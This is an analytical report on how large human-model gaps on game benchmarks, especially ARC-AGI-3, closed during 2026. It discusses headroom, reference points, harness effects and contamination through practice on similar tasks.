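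Connect Four is too large for the researchers to check every move easily, so they had each of the three strongest models play ten games against a player that moved at random and ten against a fairly strong program that judges moves by playing out thousands of random continuations. Every model won all its games against the random player and lost all its games against the program, so neither set of win rates could rank the models.

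Even so, the models almost certainly have room to improve. They lost to the program after about ten moves of their own, whereas in a game between perfect players, each would make at least 20. To measure progress towards that level, the researchers would need opponents of intermediate strength, which they could get by letting the same program play out fewer continuations before each move.

### How far past people did Astra get?

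With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need substantially more actions than people, even after learning to finish the games.

Because level scores are capped, most of this lead doesn't show in the final score. Astra scored 98.6% in that run, slightly less than a model would get by matching the baseline on every level, though that model would use about twice as many actions as Astra did.

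The score can barely rise further, but models could still get more efficient. The Foundation's other two reference points would help show by how much. In an invented level, the human baseline is 60 actions, the best first attempt by any tester took 35, and someone who already knows the rules needs 20. A model that finishes in 29 actions gets the maximum score from the official formula, but it used nine more actions than someone who already knows the rules would.

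A newcomer needs some of those nine actions to learn the rules. A model that needed only 20 actions on its first attempt would have been very lucky or have seen the game before. The lowest count a player could reliably achieve on a first attempt is probably above 20, and no one knows what it is for the real games. Publishing Astra's action counts next to the other two reference points would at least show how close Astra is to the best human first attempts.

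Changing the harness can also restore some room for scores to differ. Astra's score depended much more on reasoning effort with the Standard harness, which deletes the model's reasoning after every move, than with the Provider Adapter. Scores on the same games could therefore still differ widely under the Standard harness, but those differences are worth measuring only if people will use models in that kind of setup.

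### Four combinations of gap and headroom

The table gives an example of each combination. The last column shows whether the benchmark could also rank the best models.

| Gap | Headroom | Example | Could it rank the best models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Much | ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026: 100% for people, 0.5% for the best model | Barely: all four models were within 0.4 points |
| Large | Little | Invented game: players choose between two doors 100 times, and a sound gives away the safe one. People score 95. The harness passes on only pictures, so models can't expect more than 50, and the best scores 48 | No: everyone is guessing |
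| None | Much | LLM-WikiRace: three models beat people on the daily games, but the best model wins 29% of the hard ones | Partly: the top five range from 16% to 29% on the hard games |
| None | Little | ARC-AGI-1 in November 2026: 98.5% for the best models, 97% and 98% for the two human testers | No: several models have exactly the same score |

The result in the invented game is possible only because people and models play under different conditions. If the models could hear the sound, the human score would show that 95 was reachable, and the headroom would be at least 47 points. A builder who sees a large gap and no progress over several generations of models should therefore check whether the harness leaves out something people rely on.

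ARC-AGI-1 also shows that a judgment about saturation can quickly go out of date. Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but they used scores from before the top models on it tied.

### Reference points that help

**Random play** marks the bottom of the scale. Comparing models with it would show whether a score of 0.5% is better than chance, which matters most when every model scores near the bottom. A simple search program is a harder baseline to beat. In a 2025 preview competition for ARC-AGI-3, the winning entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games using a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and used this to guide its exploration. If a language model scores lower than such a program on the same games, its score is little evidence that it understands them.

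**Optimal play** is the best possible result, so it is the only one of these reference points that measures headroom directly. It can be determined exactly in some games, such as the shortest route in LLM-WikiRace or perfect play in Nim. For most video games, benchmark builders can only estimate it. When players have to discover the rules, the best result for someone who already knows them may also be unreachable on a first attempt.

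Reporting several human percentiles helps show how much a model can still improve. If the median player scores 40 and the player at the 90th percentile scores 85, a model that scores 45 has passed half of the players but still has a lot to gain. If the player at the 90th percentile scores only 43, either the game gives skilled players little advantage or none of the players had time to develop any skill. Percentiles can't show how much room there is above the best player.

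**Ratings from head-to-head games** have no fixed maximum. In the Elo system, used in chess, a 400-point lead means a player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, counting a draw as half a point. A stronger model can earn a higher rating by beating the current leader, so ratings can keep separating models after all of them have passed the best humans. But ratings only compare the players in the pool, so they don't show how far the leader is from perfect play. They also stop separating the best players once those players always draw with each other, as perfect players do in tic-tac-toe.

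Builders could make similar comparisons in single-player games. For ARC-AGI-3, they could count the levels on which one model used fewer actions than another, without any cap. This count could rank two models that both score 100%. It would have helped much less in March 2026, when two models would have tied on most levels because neither finished them.

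## How long have large gaps lasted?

The size of the first gap was a very poor guide to how long ARC-AGI-3 would last. Its launch announcement put people at 100% and models at 0.26%, and a reader who inferred that models would need years to catch up would have been badly wrong.

### ARC-AGI-3 after its launch

The table lists official scores on hidden games. All but the last row used the 55 semi-private games.

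| Date (2026) | System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.4% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
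| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Provider Adapter | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| December | Tufa Labs' entry in the offline competition | Its own, on limited hardware | 72.6% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the November scores for the Standard harness after the Foundation released its annual results on 4 December. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. This must be the Provider Adapter score, since the model's Standard score is 81.2%.

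Scores barely changed in the two months after the launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, neither of which beat the launch record. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% around the start of June, and Astra reached 100% three months later with the Provider Adapter. A straight line through the March and June records would have put 100% about 18 years away.

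The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable. ARC Prize made its human baseline more lenient in April, and its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a reworded default prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes forward. The same post mentions a $10,000 testing limit, whereas Astra's best Standard run cost about $26,000. These changes may have helped the later models a little, but they can't plausibly explain a rise from 0.5% to 81%.

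The competition entries should have their own row because they run offline under strict hardware limits and the Foundation tests them on the 55 fully private games. According to ARC Prize (2026), the three leading entries in June ran open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of the leading labs. Banwait gives a score of 1.21 for an early winner, so this track also improved a lot within the year.

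The Foundation claimed that ARC-AGI-3 was the only unsaturated benchmark of its kind "as of March 2026". If saturation means reaching the human baseline, ARC-AGI-3 stayed unsaturated for just over five months with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, it was still unsaturated in December, when the best score was 19 points below the baseline. Scores with the Standard harness also still separated the leading models. Fable 5.2 scored 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra and 31 higher than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although all three scored above 97% with the Provider Adapter.

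*ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency on average across all the private games, but Astra's official score covers only the semi-private half. The other half is reserved for the competition, and Faisal reports that no one has yet claimed its $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

### The record of earlier gaps

The gap on ARC-AGI-1 lasted much longer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that language models took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. A preview of o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024.

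The slow start is partly a result of looking only at language models. The winning program in the 2020 competition already solved about 20% of the private tasks, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best competition entry of 2024 solved 53.5%. The gap between humans and the best system of any kind closed more gradually.

When o3's score jumped, ARC Prize predicted that the model might score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. The prediction about o3 was correct, though the 3% that Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 was for the released version, which differed from the preview. But the gap didn't last. ARC Prize lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

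The table shows how long language models took to reach 75% on each benchmark. That score is a convenient common mark, though it isn't human level on all of them (the average person solved about two thirds of ARC-AGI-2).

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | First listed score above 75% | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7%, December 2024 | About 5 years |
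| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 89.2%, June 2026 | 15 months at most |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | 0.5% | 81.2%, November 2026 | 7 to 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | March 2026 | None | 99.9%, September 2026 | 5 months |

The three benchmarks began with almost the same gap, but the time models took to close most of it varied by a factor of about twelve. The gaps were similar because the Foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI systems. A huge gap at launch is almost a requirement for release, so readers can't use it to predict whether a benchmark will last five months or five years.

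Game benchmarks outside the ARC series give a less complete picture:

- **AI GameStore.** GPT-5.6 Sol's above-median result with VISTA in October covers only the ten public games, so it doesn't update the original study's best score of 8.5% on all 100.
- **Clembench.** The human lead shrank from about 29 points in 2024 to less than 5 in 2025, partly because the later comparison was fairer. That comparison is now more than a year old, and newer models may well have passed the human score.
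- **Concept and TurtleSoup-Bench.** The published comparisons with people date from 2025. The best models trailed by 57 and about 13 points, and those studies include no later scores that would show whether the gaps have closed.
- **Atari.** In 2015, DQN fell short of 75% of the tester's score on 20 of 49 games. It took until 2020 for one program to beat the usual human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set.

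#### What a handful of cases can show

ARC-AGI-3 shows that a gap of nearly 100 points doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last even half a year. These cases can't show how long gaps usually last, or that the size of a gap never matters.

The shrinking lifespans in the ARC series are weaker evidence than they look. Three random lifespans would fall in decreasing order one time in six. The cases also aren't independent, because one organisation built all three benchmarks and the same generation of models closed the last two gaps. ARC-AGI-2 came out a year before ARC-AGI-3, yet models were close to the top of both by September 2026. General progress in 2026 probably explains when those two gaps closed better than any feature of the gaps does.

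Gaps that close unusually quickly also attract attention. A benchmark that models still fail after three years may get little mention once researchers have moved on, which would make gaps seem to close faster than they do.

### How steady progress can look sudden

Models may improve steadily at the individual steps of a task while their scores barely move. Suppose a player must make 20 correct decisions in a row to finish a level, and each decision has the same chance *e* of being wrong. The chance of finishing the level is (1 − *e*)^20. In the table, each row's error rate is half that of the row above.

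| Chance of an error per decision | Chance of finishing the level |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 1.25% | 78% |

A player who never makes a mistake would be about 100 points ahead of the first model and about 99 points ahead of the second. The gaps are nearly equal, but the second model has half the error rate and would score 12% if that rate halved again. This floor effect obscures how far a model has progressed and therefore how soon the gap will close.

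In real games, players can recover from many mistakes, and the decisions aren't equally hard or independent, but the general pattern applies to any task that requires many things to go right. It would help explain why a forecast based on the first few points of progress was so far off.

### New abilities and better memory

Some jumps are too large for this explanation alone. GPT-4o was far stronger than GPT-3 but gained only 5 points on ARC-AGI-1, while o3 gained another 70 within months. François Chollet's explanation in ARC Prize's post is that earlier language models could retrieve and apply learned patterns but couldn't combine them into a new solution for an unfamiliar task. He thinks o3 could, because it searched through many possible chains of reasoning before answering.

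Chollet says his description of how o3 works is speculation. The scores do support the broader point that making the older kind of model larger wasn't enough. But o3 differed in other ways too. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. Using 172 times as much computing power also raised o3's score from 75.7% to 87.5%, at a cost of about $4,560 per task, compared with the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

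The clearest example on ARC-AGI-3 is Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, less than two months after Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. Both scores come from the Standard harness, so most of the improvement must have come from the model. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the ARC Prize team attributed the gains to stronger logical reasoning and saw the model translate games into algebra, including its own equations for reflections.

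This is consistent with the high scores coming from a previously missing ability, but doesn't prove that they did. The team observed the algebra and the high scores together and didn't test whether one caused the other.

A gap can also close without a new model. OpenAI notes that no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first in the public game cd82. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI changed how the harness handled memory. If a human-model gap is largely due to lost memory, it can disappear when testers change a setting, and trends in model ability would not predict when that happens.

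Scores from specialised harnesses would have been a better guide to how long the gap would last than its size was. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of about 99% when the official record on the hidden games was still 7.8%. The score was self-reported and covered only public games. The procedure was also favourable, because the team reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, the score showed that existing models could play such games well under some conditions. ARC Prize had good reasons to keep such scores off its official leaderboard, but anyone predicting when the gap would close should have taken them seriously.

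### Practice on similar tasks

A benchmark's designers can keep its test tasks secret, but developers can still train models on tasks of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work for the older puzzle benchmarks:

1. A model generates new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions, which is easy because each puzzle has an exact answer.
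4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process.

This could produce millions of puzzles. If they cover the possible rules densely enough, a hidden test puzzle will resemble one the model has already practised, so the model will need much less of the adaptability the test is supposed to measure.

The Foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. ARC puzzles reach a model as grids of digits, each standing for one of ten colours. The Foundation's evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta.

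A model that picked two different colours at random from the ten would get both right about one time in 90, and a model unfamiliar with ARC would be unlikely to turn digits into colours at all. So Gemini 3's training data almost certainly included ARC material. But the colour code and many ARC puzzles had been public since 2019, and a model could have learned both from ordinary web pages and code. The example doesn't show whether Google generated ARC-style puzzles for training, or how many points of the model's score came from familiarity with ARC.

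The competition gives stronger evidence that practice can raise scores. In 2025, the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% using a model with 4 billion parameters and synthetic training puzzles. Faisal reports that a year later the winner reached 91.25%, while a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. The smaller model can't have had much general knowledge, yet its score was more than ten times o3's 3%. The comparison is rough because the test sets may differ, but it suggests that a narrowly trained model can beat a much more capable general model on these puzzles.

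#### Did the same thing happen to ARC-AGI-3?

The same method could work for games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about systems that train on large numbers of artificially generated lookalikes. It also argues that reasoning models do best in areas where a program can check whether they have succeeded. A game that announces a win meets this condition. By the Foundation's reasoning, then, developers could train for ARC-AGI-3.

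It is unclear whether they did, and ARC Prize's posts on Opus 5 and Astra don't discuss the possibility. Memorising the public games doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the rise by July, because scores on the hidden games rose too. Sol and Opus 5 did only somewhat worse on the hidden games than on the public ones, even though the Foundation had designed the hidden games to be harder. But a model that had practised on thousands of invented games in the same format could improve on both sets, so the comparison can't rule out that kind of practice.

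### Hidden games and new games

Hiding the test is the usual defence against memorisation, and ARC-AGI-3 relies on it much more than ARC-AGI-2 did. It has more than four hidden games for every public one, while ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The Foundation also deliberately gave the hidden games different mechanics, to reduce the advantage of systems tuned to the public games. This seems to have had some effect, as ARC Prize reports that the developer of June's third-placed entry found results on public games a poor guide to competition results.

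The semi-private games are less well protected than the fully private ones because the game frames pass through a developer's servers whenever testers run a model through its API. From July to November 2026, ARC Prize listed ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 releases by eight developers, which is a lot of exposure for 55 games. There is no public sign that anyone misused the frames. Tufa Labs' system scored 72.6% running offline on games that no outside model developer should have seen, so high scores on unseen ARC-AGI-3 games are evidently possible without a leak.

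Benchmark builders can also replace the games regularly. Ying and colleagues plan to do this with AI GameStore, which is feasible because each game takes about half an hour of work. New games make old leaks useless, but they are a weaker defence against practice, because a developer could use a similar process to adapt titles from the same app stores with equally little work and train on the results.

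Each new game added to a benchmark needs its own human baseline, an expense that static tests avoid. The testing is affordable, but a new group of players may be better or worse than the last one. Benchmark builders could keep some old games in the test for a while to check whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the new baseline.

Neither remedy would have kept ARC-AGI-3 unsaturated for much longer. Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games that, as far as anyone knows, it had never seen, so it would probably have done about as well on another 55 games of the same kind. New games can prevent prior exposure from inflating a score, but they restore a gap only if they require something models still can't do.

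### Planned replacement

ARC Prize doesn't regard the short life of ARC-AGI-3 as a failure. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people a moving target that makes new versions necessary, and ARC Prize's post on Astra says the series is designed to evolve with frontier AI. At launch, ARC Prize said that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove a system was an AGI. The Astra post adds that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format and that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

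A benchmark can be useful even after models solve it. ARC-AGI-3 recorded a large change in what models could do, as its builders wanted. In 2024, Chollet had set out a test for the ARC-AGI series as a whole, writing that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks "that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible."

By that standard, how long any single gap lasts matters less than whether designers can keep finding new ones. But if designers fail to find tasks that show a gap, that might mean either that none exist or that the designers haven't thought of them yet. It is also easier to build a benchmark that lasts five months than one that lasts five years, and builders who want to track progress from year to year need the longer-lived kind, because a score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, can't be placed on the same scale as a score on ARC-AGI-2.

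Replacing a benchmark also takes time. Faisal reports that the Foundation is aiming to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, at least four months after Astra reached the human baseline. Until then, the best models have much room to improve on ARC-AGI-3 only when they use the Standard harness. ARC-AGI-4 will focus on tasks that require inventing new ideas, and its human baseline may be harder to establish. Untrained people could learn an ARC-AGI-3 game in about 20 minutes, but many of them may also find invention difficult.
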